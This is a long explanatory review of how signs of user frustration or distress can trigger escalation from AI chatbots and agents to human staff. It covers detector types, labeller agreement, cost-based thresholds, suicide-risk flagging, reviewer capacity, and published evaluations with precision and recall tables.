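# User emotional signals as triggers for human oversight of AI agents

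## How a user's emotion becomes a call for a human

Many companies have an AI system answer customers first and have people handle what it cannot. Escalation means passing a conversation or task from the AI system to a human, who may take it over, review it or notify someone. An emotional trigger is a rule for escalating when the user's words, voice or behaviour suggest an emotion such as anger or despair. An outcome trigger is a rule for escalating when there are signs that the task itself is failing or risky, such as repeated errors, a low predicted chance of success or an irreversible action. Both triggers apply to chatbots that only answer questions and to AI agents, which also carry out tasks such as booking a flight or paying a refund.

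*Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues, 2017) includes an anonymised conversation in which the two triggers appear at different times. A customer with two quotes for a flight asks for the details of each ticket, and the chatbot replies with instructions for buying one. The customer says they do not want to buy before they know the details, and receives instructions for renting a car. They ask whether they are talking to a real person, learn that they are not, and complain of a random answer about car rental. The chatbot replies that it is not trained on that and suggests rephrasing. In their fifth message, the customer calls the service pointless and asks for a live person.

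An outcome trigger that counts rejected answers could fire at the second message, and one that counts admissions of failure would fire at the "not trained" reply. An emotional trigger has little to detect before the fourth message, which is a calmly worded complaint. A list of swear words would never fire. A classifier of positive and negative language would probably fire at "pointless", but by then the customer has already asked outright for a human. No trigger would have helped here, because the company had no live agents on the chat.

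### From signal to human

Systems can detect emotion from a user's word choice, capitals and punctuation in text, and also from pitch, loudness, tempo and pauses on the telephone. Ang, Dhillon and colleagues found in *Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog* that slow speech, drawn-out sounds and high pitch were associated with frustration among callers to automated travel lines. Behaviour is also a signal, especially repetition. Sandbank and colleagues converted each message into the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, and treated two messages from the same customer as a rephrasing when their similarity was at least 0.8. They also warned that frustrated customers may not use capitals, profanity or extreme punctuation.

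A detector judges from these signals whether a user is frustrated. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) compared the main types of detector on real calls to a system that books appointments and routes callers, where a user's turn averaged only 3.1 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their company's detector was a keyword list that marked a whole conversation as frustrated if it contained one insult, swear word or openly negative word. It takes little computation and raised no false alarms in their test, but it caught about 1% of the frustrated conversations.

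A sentiment classifier sorts text into positive and negative, and the team counted all negative text as frustration. An emotion classifier picks from a fixed set such as anger, fear, joy and sadness, so someone must decide which emotions should trigger a call for a human. The team chose anger and disgust for one model, and dissatisfaction and abuse for another. Both types of classifier had trouble with polite language. When the input was the full conversation, the system's own apologies could push the result towards negative.

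Breakdown features measure how similar a user's successive messages are, how often the system repeats itself and how long the conversation has run, and they ignore emotional vocabulary. Finally, a language model can read the whole conversation along with a description of frustration, and return a one or a zero. The description that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues wrote lists profanity and hostility, but also repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long conversations that leave the task undone. A model given this description is partly an outcome trigger, even though it is named for an emotion, which makes it harder to claim that it succeeds by reading emotion.

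Many detectors produce a score, and the designer must choose what the score covers. Sandbank and colleagues used both the most negative single message and the average over the conversation. The choice matters because a user's mood can recover. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) gave 257 people a series of tasks with a prototype banking and insurance chatbot. At different points they staged a conversational breakdown, in which the user and chatbot have trouble understanding each other. Users' emotion and their trust in the chatbot for the task at hand suffered, then recovered when it completed a later task. A trigger that fires at the lowest point will therefore sometimes call a human when the chatbot's next good answer would have improved the user's mood.

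The threshold is the score at which the system acts. Lowering it catches more troubled users but also interrupts more untroubled ones. The right threshold depends on the stakes. *How to find trouble in communication* (Batliner, Fischer and colleagues, 2002) points out that a company that cannot risk a dissatisfied customer should treat many more utterances as emotional. A language model that answers only one or zero also has a threshold, which is implicit in the wording of its instructions. A positive result need not lead to a handoff. In the deployed customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model can signal a handoff, but fixed rules about the state of the dialogue determine whether it happens.

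The human's role then varies. In a takeover, the person enters the conversation and finishes it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies takeovers at Alibaba, where an algorithm flags chats for technical or emotional trouble and supervisors can also step in on their own judgment. In a review before notification, a person reads the flagged conversation and decides whether to alert somebody outside it, such as a relative or an emergency service.

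An audit after the conversation comes too late to help that user, but it can correct the escalation rule. *SCOPE* (2026) includes such a check. A language model judges from the full conversation whether escalation was warranted and from the agent's last reply whether it happened, and the agent passes if the two answers match. A ticket that a human specialist will handle counts as escalation, but a telephone number for the user to call does not.

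### Counting the errors

Sandbank and colleagues asked expert judges to mark conversations so bad that the judges would want a human to step in and save the conversation. In a sample of 1,100 conversations from one company's sales chatbot, at least three of the four judges marked the same 95. The counts below are calculated from the team's published rates for its detector and rounded to whole conversations.

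| | Needed a human | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 85 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 95 | 1,005 | 1,100 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all conversations that truly belong to the class: 95 of 1,100, or 8.6%.
- **Recall** is the share of those conversations that the detector flags: 75 of 95, or 79%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged conversations that deserved the flag: 75 of 160, or 47%.
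- **False positive rate** is the share of conversations outside the class that the detector flags anyway: 85 of 1,005, or 8.5%.

More than half the flags are wrong, even with a false positive rate of only 8.5%, because the conversations that needed no help outnumber the others by more than ten to one. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If the base rate fell to 1% while recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would drop below 9%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here because a detector that never flagged anything would be correct on about 91% of these conversations. Many studies therefore report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.59 for this detector.

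### Which emotion, and whose reading of it

Frustration arises when an obstacle keeps someone from satisfying a need, according to the definition that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues take from the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz. In customer service, the obstacle is usually the system. Distress is suffering in the user's own life, up to suicidal crisis, whether or not the system caused it. A refund resolves the frustration of a user who couldn't get one, but a user who tells the same chatbot that they see no reason to go on needs a person who knows how to respond, even if they got their refund.

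Errors are also more serious in a crisis than in a case of frustration. A missed crisis may lead to a death rather than a lost customer, and a needless call to a relative exposes a private conversation, whereas a needless transfer wastes a few minutes of staff time. A single score for negative feeling is not enough for both decisions, because each needs its own threshold and a different kind of person to respond.

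A detector for either emotion is trained or tested on the judgments of labellers, who infer what users feel from their words or voice. Labellers can miss feelings that users don't express. Batliner and colleagues had people schedule appointments with a system designed to malfunction. In a questionnaire afterwards, speakers reported that they had grown really annoyed but had made no attempt to show it, because they believed they were talking to a computer.

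Labellers also miss some of the emotion that writers express. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from the people who wrote them. The writers labelled the emotion they had felt at the event behind the post and the emotion they had expressed in it, and three readers then labelled each of 1,440 posts. Individual readers identified the expressed emotion with an average F1 of 0.47, and anger with 0.44, but they matched one another better, at 0.57. Readers thus partly share an interpretation that the writer does not, and a detector trained on their labels will learn it. Testing the detector against other readers' labels cannot reveal this gap. The posts included pictures, so the size of the gap may differ in service chats.

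Language models also often mislabel the emotions people express in writing. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with human labellers on 729 posts whose writers had named the emotions they expressed. The models found more of those emotions, with a recall of 0.50 against 0.29 for labellers of the writer's own age group, gender and race, but their labels were no more likely to be correct, with a precision of 0.38 for both.

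Labellers also disagree with each other. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Ang and colleagues obtained 0.47 for annoyance and frustration in speech, and Hernandez Caralt and colleagues obtained 0.48 for frustration in whole conversations. When Sandbank and colleagues asked whether a human ought to step in, their judges reached 0.72. The comparison is loose because the judges and the material differed, but it suggests that people agree more easily on whether a conversation needs a human than on whether a user is frustrated. *Helping Customers in Distress (2026)* reports a similar contrast for a triage agent based on a language model. The agent's handoffs had precision and recall above 90%, but automated and human ratings of qualities such as empathy and frustration agreed only around 60% of the time.

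A request for a human shows what the user wants, but not necessarily how they feel. A calm customer may prefer a person for a complicated claim, while a furious one may never think to ask. For this reason, Hernandez Caralt and colleagues rejected requests for an operator, along with hang-ups, as proxies for frustration and used hand-made labels instead. Beaver and Freeman (2016), in *Detection of User Escalation in Human-Computer Interactions*, define an escalation request as a user's request for another channel to complete a task. They distinguish detecting these requests from proactive escalation, in which the system acts before the user asks. To find such requests in real data, they combined several classifiers with features of the conversation. Once a system detects a request, it can honour it without guessing how the user feels.

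### Origins, 2000 to 2017

The idea comes from telephone call centres. The accuracy of the early systems is no guide to what current models can do. *Emotion Recognition Agents in Real World* (Petrushin, 2000) described a prototype at Andersen Consulting that ranked voice messages by emotion and suggested which employee should return each call. It separated "agitation" from "calm" with 77% accuracy on messages recorded by eighteen amateur actors. Agitation included happiness, so a delighted caller could be classed with an angry one. Two years later, Ang and colleagues studied people who were not acting, and named transferring angry users to a human operator as one purpose of detecting emotion. Frustration made up 0.72% of their labels, which they attributed to the callers not planning real trips.

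Batliner and colleagues compared speech from an actor, people reading sentences aloud, and people talking to the faulty appointment system, which a hidden experimenter controlled. The voice revealed less about the speaker's emotion as the speech came closer to real use. The system kept announcing, for no reason, that an appointment at four in the morning was impossible. One speaker answered politely at first, but later called the machine a "snore-bag" and simply repeated his proposal. The team argued that by the time a customer shows open anger, it is most likely too late to save the dialogue. They proposed looking instead for signs of "trouble in communication", such as repetition.

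Researchers at AT&T had already built a program to predict task failure. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) describes this work, which produced its first results in 1999. The researchers used 4,692 live calls to an automated operator. About a third of the calls failed, meaning that the caller hung up, a human monitor took over, or the system completed the wrong task. Using only the first two exchanges, the program was about 80% accurate at predicting whether a call would fail, compared with 67% for always guessing success. In one call, the caller wanted to know the amount of a bill. The system misheard this as a request to charge a call to another number, asked for the digits, and thanked the caller for providing them. The transcript contains no complaint, so an emotional trigger would have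 had nothing to detect.

Researchers at IBM combined the two lines of work. In *EHCTool*, Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues (2017) demonstrated software that alerts chatbot designers to points where users are likely to express emotion, so that the designers can write better responses. In their paper on egregious conversations, most of the same team credit that work with suggesting that emotions could trigger escalation to a human. Six of the sixteen features in the detector they built next involve negative feeling, and the other ten cover such things as repeated answers, rephrased questions and replies of "not trained".

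## Theory: when an emotional signal justifies the cost of a human

Calling a human pays when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation ends badly without a human, *b* the loss that a human would avert in that case, and *c* the cost of the call. The company pays *c* whether or not the conversation was heading for trouble, and saves *b* with probability *p*. It should therefore escalate when *pb* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*b*. If a call takes $6 of staff time and would avert a $30 loss, the threshold is 20%. (These amounts are illustrative, and the examples below reuse them.)

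The rule is a form of cost-sensitive classification, which picks the action with the lowest expected cost rather than the most likely label. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a company with a 20% threshold should send a human into many conversations that would have ended well without one.

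Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A designer might enter zero for every correct decision, $6 for a needless call and $30 for a missed one. This omits the cost of staff time when the call was needed, so the threshold becomes *c*/(*c* + *b*), or 17%, instead of 20%. The value of *b* also varies between conversations, since more is at stake in a lost booking than in a question about opening hours. It depends on whose losses count too, so a company that ignores the user's wasted evening will arrive at a smaller *b* and call humans less often.

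### Scores and probabilities

The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the conversations given a 20% chance of ending badly do end badly. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same rule to language models that must either act on their own prediction or hand the decision to a human. It proves that only one threshold minimises the expected cost when estimates are calibrated, and that a systematic bias in either direction raises that cost.

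They then tested eight models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would usually escalate even when certain to be right. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of model-condition combinations. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of cost-optimal choices from 65% to 87%. A designer who only tells a model to escalate "when necessary" therefore doesn't know what threshold it will apply.

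A detector's scores are also distorted when an emotion is more or less common in use than in training. For example, if a detector learned from equal numbers of frustrated and calm conversations, it might give a new conversation an 80% chance of frustration, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of the company's real conversations are frustrated, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, or 17%. Elkan proves this correction in general. It assumes that frustrated conversations look the same in training as in use, and that calm ones do too. This may not hold when the detector moves to another company or language. Even a corrected score is only the probability of an emotion, while the rule requires the probability that the conversation ends badly.

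### Different thresholds for frustration and crisis

In a suicidal crisis, *b* is so large that a very small *p* can justify a call. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues) calculates how accurate a prediction must be for an intervention to be cost-effective. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, report that safety planning with telephone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would attempt suicide, or if at least 0.07% would die by it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%. According to HealthDay's *Suicide risk prediction models appear cost effective in clinical practice* (2021), the contact and follow-up cost $96 a year in health care.

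These percentages are averages over everyone flagged, but *c*/*b* applies to each person, so a programme can pass the test on average and still include people for whom the call isn't worth its cost. The figures also come from American primary care, so they indicate only the order of magnitude to use for a chatbot.

A threshold this low is defensible only if the intervention is gentle. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept low precision where being flagged does no harm. But if staff alert a relative or the police, *c* must also include fear, lost privacy and the chance that the user never confides in anyone again. A crisis system therefore needs a separate threshold for each action, low for a private review and much higher for telling an outsider. Showing a helpline number has such a low *c* that the threshold may fall below the average user's risk. In that case, the company can show the number to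 everyone without a detector.

Psychiatrists disagree about whether such predictions are useful. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They conclude that services should give adequate care to all patients instead of selecting some by risk. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* rejects low precision as a reason to dismiss a model and proposes judging it by its net benefit, which weighs correct flags against needless ones.

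Net benefit follows from the threshold rule. Each correct call gains *b* − *c* and each needless call loses *c*, so with *t* = *c*/*b*, a needless call cancels *t*/(1 − *t*) of a correct one. The sales chatbot's detector in the table above raised 75 correct flags and 85 wrong ones. At a 20% threshold, each wrong flag cancels a quarter of a correct one, which leaves a net benefit of 53.75 correct calls, worth $1,290. Calling a human into all 1,100 conversations would lose $3,750. The detector is useful even though most of its flags are wrong, so the defenders of prediction are right about precision. But a positive net benefit doesn't help the people in Pokorny's low-risk group whom the model missed.

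### What emotion adds to the outcome signals

A system usually has outcome signals already, such as a count of failed answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value *v* of a signal as the expected loss that a decision-maker could avoid by making the best use of it. The added value of emotion *E* given outcome signals *O* is then *v*(*E* | *O*) = *v*(*E*, *O*) − *v*(*O*). *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure and notes that a small result can mean either that the signal is uninformative or that the decision-maker has already used its information.

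The table compares two invented services with 1,000 conversations each. They have the same number of angry users and the same number of bad endings, and differ only in how many of the bad endings involve angry users.

| Failed answers | User | Conversations | End badly, service A | End badly, service B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Angry | 50 | 20 (40%) | 20 (40%) |
| Two or more | Calm | 50 | 20 (40%) | 20 (40%) |
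| Fewer | Angry | 100 | 4 (4%) | 28 (28%) |
| Fewer | Calm | 800 | 32 (4%) | 8 (1%) |

At the 20% threshold, an outcome trigger in either service escalates the first 100 conversations and gains 40 × $30 − 100 × $6 = $600. In service A, adding anger to this trigger has no value. Angry users' conversations end badly more often than calm users' (16% against 6%), but once the system has counted the failed answers, the risk is 40% or 4% whether the user is angry or calm.

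In service B, anger reveals failures that the count of failed answers misses. For example, the chatbot might state a refund rule fluently but incorrectly, so the log records a success even though the customer knows the answer is wrong. Escalating the 100 angry users with few recorded failures gains another 28 × $30 − 100 × $6 = $240. An emotional trigger alone would have gained $540 in this service, so testing emotion by itself would overstate what it adds to the count by $300.

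A change in *p* is necessary here but not sufficient. If anger raised the risk from 40% to 60% among users with two failed answers, the company would still call a human for all of them, because both figures exceed 20%. Emotion can also matter through *b*, if an angry customer is more likely than a calm one to leave for good after the same failure. Both calculations assume a stable relationship between anger and these outcomes, but it may change once users learn that expressing anger brings a human.

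Two signals together can also provide stronger evidence than either one alone. In an example from Amin et al., a disease affects 0.1% of people, and two tests each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, but two mean an 83.1% chance if the tests err independently. An emotion detector and an outcome trigger do not err independently if both rely on the same repeated requests.

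### One million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people per million users. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 1,350 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 of the other 998,500 users, so its precision would be about 12% (1,350 of 11,335). OpenAI writes that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, and compares the problem to testing for rare diseases.

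The assumed detector is a good one. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of models that predict these outcomes, found pooled recall generally below 50% and false positive rates below 10%. At 50% and 10%, the million users would produce 750 correct flags and 99,850 false ones, a precision of 0.7%. A chatbot's detector may do better, because recognising a stated intention is easier than predicting a future act. The 0.15% counts only people who state their intention, so the calculation leaves out users in crisis who never do.

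Precision also depends on whether flags are counted per user or per message. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators, and with the same error rates the precision per message would be only 4%. If errors were independent, a user who sends fifty harmless messages would have about a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% per user therefore requires a far lower rate per message.

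Reviewers could read each flagged conversation before anyone takes further action. If they confirm 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 1,283 true and 499 false flags remain, and precision rises from 12% to 72%. Overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5% because reviewers wrongly dismiss some true flags, and they never see the 150 users the detector missed. At ten minutes per conversation, the reading takes about 1,890 hours a week, or 47 full-time reviewers, for every million users.

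The gain depends on the reviewers' independence. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats an AI system's recommendation as new evidence even though it rests on facts the person has already counted. A reviewer may make this mistake after seeing an alarming label and then the alarming words that caused it. If reviewers confirmed 20% of the false flags instead of 5%, precision would reach only 39%.

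### When reviewers are scarce

Suppose the company can review only 5,000 flags a week instead of 11,335. If it chose them at random, reviewers would reach about 595 of the 1,350 true ones. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) proves that the best policy under a fixed capacity is to rank people by their probability of being in need and work down the list until the places run out. The threshold then becomes the score of the last person who fits, even if *c*/*b* is much lower. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes health system leaders who similarly weigh capacity alongside accuracy when they decide what share of patients to treat as high-risk. An emotional signal can also become more valuable when reviews are scarce, because the rise from 40% to 60% that made no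 difference above now determines who is reviewed first.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that adding capacity usually helps more people than improving the prediction, unless the prediction is very poor or nearly perfect. They checked this result on records of German jobseekers. It doesn't carry over directly to crisis flags, because their model assumes that false positives do no harm, and one of their main conditions is that capacity does not exceed the number of people in need. Here, the capacity of 5,000 reviews is already more than three times the 1,500 users in crisis.

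Research on learning to defer studies systems that learn from data whether to decide a case themselves or pass it to an expert. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) observes that most of this work considers one model and one human, and learns the rule in advance from labelled cases. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) points out that in the classical setting, each deferral also has a fixed cost and the expert answers immediately.

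Neither assumption holds when cases queue. Each new case delays the ones behind it, so Lykouris and Weng send a post to reviewers only if the loss a review would avoid exceeds the estimated cost of the added congestion. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the optimal rule for a language model backed by experts. The threshold is still *c*/*b*, but *c* now includes the delay this case causes for later ones. If a $6 call also causes $3 worth of delay for others, the threshold rises from 20% to 30%. Averages can hide such congestion. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes that balancing a team's work over a month is not the same as balancing it daily.

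Learning creates a further problem because the system gets feedback only on the cases it defers. Saketos and colleagues show that a system can become too confident about one kind of case, stop deferring it, and so lose the feedback that would correct the mistake. This could easily happen with calm users whose conversations are failing. If the trigger never selects their conversations, reviewers never label them, and retraining on the reviewers' labels will not reveal the omission. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm counters this by assuming the worst about kinds of cases with little feedback, which sends more of them to experts early on. A company could also have reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations, though this would use some of their capacity.

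Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption when studying a weaker model that can hand its work to a stronger one. The same algebra fits a human helper. If the helper succeeds with probability *q*, the system succeeds with probability *s*, and a failure costs *L*, escalation is worthwhile when (*q* − *s*)*L* exceeds its cost, *c*. If *s* is 75% and a failure costs $30, a perfect helper brings an expected gain of $7.50, enough to justify a $6 call, but a helper who succeeds 90% of the time brings only $4.50. The value of *q* may also vary. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as a function of the work a person has already done.

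### The cost of delay

A human can prevent only harm that has not yet happened. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a harmful post does damage in every period it stays online, so a later review prevents less. A failing conversation may work the same way, because the user loses time and patience with each message. Suppose *b* starts at $30 and falls by $4 with every message after the first failure. The threshold for a $6 call is 20% at first, 43% after four messages and 100% after six, after which a call costs more than it can save.

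A less accurate signal can therefore be worth more if it arrives earlier. Suppose 100 conversations have a first failure and 40 of them will end badly. An outcome trigger that escalates all 100 after two messages gains 40 × $22 − 100 × $6 = $280. An emotional trigger that waits until the fifth message and flags 40 conversations, 32 of them correctly, gains 32 × $10 − 40 × $6 = $80. It would gain $464 if it were equally accurate after two messages. How much waiting reduces the gain depends on how fast *b* actually falls, but a reduction is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that human help at Alibaba was much less effective after emotional escalations.

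Waiting can also help because the next message may show whether the conversation is recovering. Shaikh treats escalation as an optimal stopping problem, in which the system compares the cost of handing over now with the expected cost of continuing for one more step and deciding again. The threshold changes over time because later steps leave fewer chances to learn. But Shaikh's model keeps the cost of a wrong answer constant, so it overstates the value of waiting wherever *b* shrinks. Waiting is most reasonable when the user is mildly frustrated, since a good answer can still repair that. In a suicidal crisis, *b* may stay high for days and then suddenly fall to zero, so a short average wait for a reviewer offers little protection if a few users wait for hours.

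## Tests on labelled conversations: how well frustration is detected

An emotional trigger is only worth using if it finds the users who are frustrated. Researchers usually test this offline by comparing a detector's output with labels that people have given to recorded conversations. Three such tests also compare emotional signals with conversational ones, but they differ in who supplied the labels. At IBM, judges decided whether a human should have stepped in. At Telepathy Labs, which runs automated telephone assistants, staff decided whether the caller was frustrated. At Tohoku University, researchers used labels from the users themselves.

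### IBM: should a human have stepped in?

Sandbank and colleagues used conversations from two companies' chatbots. The 1,100 labelled sales conversations described earlier came from company A. Judges also labelled 200 conversations from company B, whose chatbot gave technical support for software. They found 16 of these (8%) "egregious", the team's word for conversations that needed a human. Both sets were random samples of conversations with at least two turns.

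The team compared three detectors. The first used simple rules to flag a conversation if the chatbot had given a "not trained" reply or the customer had asked for a human. The second was a text model that learned from all the words on both sides, using methods developed for recognising emotion in text. The third used the sixteen emotional and conversational features mentioned earlier. The team trained the second and third detectors on company A's conversations, holding some back for testing, and then tried all three on company B's without retraining.

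| Detector | Precision (A) | Recall (A) | F1 (A) | Precision (B) | Recall (B) | F1 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Text model | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Sixteen features | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The words that marked a bad conversation at company A were almost useless for finding one at company B, where the text model found one of the 16 egregious conversations and the feature model found 13. With only 16 conversations, each one changes recall by about six points, but that cannot account for a gap of twelve. The team also read 26 egregious conversations that only the feature model had caught. Typically, the chatbot had misunderstood the request or given an unsatisfying answer, and the customer had rephrased it. Many of the requests were also new to the text model.

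It is unclear how much emotion contributed to this result. The team added features describing the chatbot's behaviour, then the customer's, then the interaction between them. The customer features were the most informative, but they mix negative emotion with rephrasing, requests for a human and the number of one-word replies. The team didn't report how the detector performs without the emotional features, so the test doesn't measure the added value of emotion as defined in the previous section. It shows that emotional and non-emotional signals together carry over to another company better than vocabulary does.

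### Telepathy Labs: is the caller frustrated?

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues collected 555 conversations from one week of real calls. In 270 of them the system was negotiating an appointment, and in 285 it was working out where to route the call. The team chose these situations because they are prone to frustration. Three of the company's experts labelled each conversation, and the team then settled disagreements by hand. The published figures imply that users were frustrated in about a third of the conversations.

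The table gives the results for the main methods. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the frustrated conversations and one for finding the others.

| Method | Input | Precision | Recall | F1, frustrated | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | User's messages | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment classifier | Whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
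| Sentiment classifier | Last message | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Emotion classifier trained on service dialogues | Last message | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Breakdown features | Whole conversation | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole conversation | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The keyword list raised no false alarms but missed almost every frustrated caller. Its macro-F1 of 0.41 looks respectable only because the list rarely flags anyone and so classifies nearly all calm callers correctly.

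When the sentiment classifier received the whole conversation, including the system's apologies, it flagged 89% of the calm conversations as frustrated. Limiting the input to the caller's last message removed the apologies and cut the false positive rate to 28%, but it also hid repetition. A caller who politely asks for the same department a third time has said nothing negative in that message, and the evidence of frustration is in the two earlier requests.

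Breakdown features do capture repetition. A simple classifier using these features flagged only 7% of the calm conversations but missed more than half of the frustrated ones. The comparison somewhat favours this classifier, because the team fitted it to this kind of data and used the sentiment and emotion classifiers without adapting them.

In long scheduling negotiations, every method misclassified some plain refusals as frustration. Someone who answers "no" to Tuesday morning, Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday morning may simply be busy. The language models made this mistake even though they were instructed to expect some back and forth over bookings. Repetition and negation are among the best signs of frustration in these calls, but they are also a normal part of finding a free slot.

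The language models' advantage came largely from the context. Given only the last message, GPT-4o without examples reached a macro-F1 of 0.67, hardly better than the sentiment classifier's 0.65. With the whole conversation, it reached 0.86. Two examples raised its score on the last message to only 0.75. This is the test's best evidence that conversational signals matter more than emotional wording, but it doesn't completely separate the two, because the earlier messages may also contain emotional language.

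Further improvement would be hard to measure on these labels. With an agreement score of only 0.48 and a third of conversations labelled frustrated, two labellers would disagree on roughly 23% of conversations. Llama differed from the final labels on about 12%, and some of these errors may be close calls that other labellers would have decided differently.

The high share of frustrated conversations also raises the measured precision. If only 5% of a service's conversations were frustrated and the error rates stayed the same, Llama's precision would fall from 75% to 24%. But tests on staged dialogues can miss how real callers behave. In EmoWOZ, a research dataset used to train one of the emotion classifiers, about 2% of users' messages are near-repeats, compared with 8% in the company's calls. The participants had no real appointment to lose, and Hernandez Caralt and colleagues observed that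 they often accepted a mistake or moved on to another goal.

### Tohoku: what users themselves report

In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 511 answers that had dissatisfied 107 ChatGPT users, together with the users' recollections of what went wrong. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used the English conversations from this collection to test whether a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction. They labelled a message as dissatisfied if it came directly after an answer the user had marked as dissatisfying. Of the 824 messages in the resulting 107 conversations, 17.8% had this label.

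The team measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages a detector's precision over all thresholds. A detector that scored messages at random would get the base rate, 17.8%. From the user's message alone, GPT-5.1 reached about 26%, with or without examples. BERT-small, a far smaller language model that the team trained on part of the data, reached 33%. The measure probably understates GPT-5.1's performance because GPT-5.1 returned only a yes or no, while BERT-small gave probabilities that rank the messages from most to least likely.

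BERT-small did almost as well without the user's reaction, scoring 32% from the chatbot's answer alone and 33% with the user's message added. These scores varied by around six points between random splits of the data. Messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have helped BERT-small recognise topics that tended to go badly. GPT-5.1 did worse when it received both texts, falling to about 20%. In one case, a user pasted a line of code unrelated to the chatbot's previous answer, and GPT-5.1 misclassified the change of subject as dissatisfaction.

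Adding the user's previous message helped most with anomaly detection, which scores how unusual an item is. One such method converts each text into a list of numbers and checks whether it has fewer other texts close to it than its neighbours do. It reached 20% with the current message alone, barely above chance, and 33% with the previous message included.

There seem to be two reasons. First, a short message may be uninformative by itself. One user asked for an Instagram biography for a shop, received one, and replied "SHORTER". That word could be an ordinary instruction, but next to the original request it shows that the answer wasn't what the user wanted. The dissatisfied messages that benefited from this context averaged 10 words, while those that scored high under every input containing the user's message averaged 28.

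Second, dissatisfied users may change how they write. Saito and colleagues compared the style of successive messages on a scale where 1 means the same style. The messages that benefited from context averaged 0.74, and the others 0.93. In one example, a user asked in a full sentence how to uninstall a program, then followed up with a clipped question about whether there was another way. The user's earlier message provides a baseline, so the detector doesn't misclassify people who always write curtly as dissatisfied.

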